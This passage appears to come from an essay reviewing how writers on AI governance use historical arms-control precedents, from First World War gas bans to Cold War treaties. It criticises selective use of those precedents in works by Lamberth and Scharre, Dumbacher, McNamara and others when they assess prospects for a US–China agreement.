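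Many of the failures happened because governments wrongly predicted how a weapon would develop. Before the First World War they banned firing poison gas in projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters at Ypres in 1915. They also required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before attacking, which left the submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed ships. In 1940 Germany and Britain were still partly refraining from bombing each other's cities when German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

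Other attempts worked, including the ban on lasers designed to blind people and the agreement to keep military bases out of Antarctica. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Governments largely gave up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more terrible but also far more useful to them. Lamberth and Scharre also found that legal status made little difference, because governments mostly obey rules out of fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind. If they are right, R Street worries too much about whether Washington signs something and too little about how Beijing could retaliate if Washington broke its word.

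The US–Soviet treaties look unusual in the survey because only two countries had to agree and most of the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime, not to using them in war. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need only two parties for as long as nobody else could build comparable systems. Lamberth and Scharre think military AI more closely resembles the industrial technologies of around 1900, when the leading powers met more than 15 times over 70 years with modest results. Hardly any of the writers in the table mention that period, apart from occasional references to Versailles or the Washington naval limits.

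A broad survey still depends on judgement. Lamberth and Scharre class the ban on biological weapons as a success. It succeeded as a ban on using them in war, but Soviet factories still made them.

The Belfer Center manifesto gives similar advice. To find precedents for the Islamic State, Allison and Niall Ferguson began with 50 earlier groups. For the rise of China, they cited a study of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. In their essays on AI, they relied on a few Cold War episodes.

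### Is the nuclear comparison itself the mistake?

Some critics would drop the nuclear precedent altogether. Dumbacher's *The Path of Most Resistance* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence would be an information technology, not an explosive weapon. She compares it with the internet, the radio spectrum and automation. Governments reached formal treaties on aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons, but they have only reports and voluntary measures to limit cyberattacks, and no agreement on automation. She therefore expects norms for AI and doubts that limits on quantities or tests would apply.

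Dumbacher's comparison gives a more sober forecast than most, but she overstates the divide when she says that information technologies have had informal arrangements at best. The International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, which govern the use of radio frequencies, are a binding treaty. Her category also fits how AI does harm better than how companies make it, because frontier AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track more easily than software.

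In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object to the nuclear model on practical grounds. They think it raises expectations too high and distracts governments from rules suited to particular industries.

The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI has no single threshold like the first atomic bomb, and that a country gains most by spreading AI through its economy and armed forces, not by racing to build the best model. The essay warns against refighting the Cold War, but then names Cold War arms control as "the precedent to replicate", because it stabilised relations with Moscow and let the American economy boom. This is the clearest case of selective use of precedent among these texts, because the author rejects the Cold War comparison when it supports racing but accepts it when it supports agreements.

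The economic claim is also doubtful. The United States fell into recession 18 months after Nixon signed the first SALT agreements. The long boom of the 1980s began in late 1982, when Reagan was rearming and the missile talks in Geneva were heading for collapse.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, written for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, partly defends the comparison with nuclear arms control. He accepts that AI is easier to copy than a bomb and that private companies have far more influence over it. But he complains that the debate is "overly selective" because it focuses too much on arms races and not enough on how rivals reduced risk. He recommends the Cold War idea of graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one country takes a small voluntary step and invites its rival to match it. He thinks the European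 Union could start, since it is behind in AI and cares less about military advantage.

McNamara is right that the usual list of precedents is short. But he too picks the part of the record that suits a favoured policy, writing for a project that the EU funded to revive multilateral cooperation. Unilateral steps have a mixed record. Gorbachev reciprocated Bush's nuclear withdrawals in 1991, but the United States never joined Gorbachev's earlier halt to nuclear testing.

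Hatz answers the critics differently, arguing that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not much alike. People can use it to describe a problem, to warn against a policy that failed, or to make an ambitious idea seem worth discussing. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues revived a 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy as a starting point for AI, knowing that governments had never adopted it. Hatz also sees a useful lesson in finding that a nuclear policy could not work for AI.

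This is a good defence of authors who borrow a method from a past agreement. Ruhl can take accident notices from the 1971 agreement without claiming that Beijing will respond to them, and engineers can learn from how inspectors counted covered warheads. The same defence doesn't cover McGuire or Dodge and Hochberg, who use the past to predict what China will do. If McGuire has misread why Gorbachev signed, Washington could follow his advice and pass up an agreement that Beijing would have accepted.
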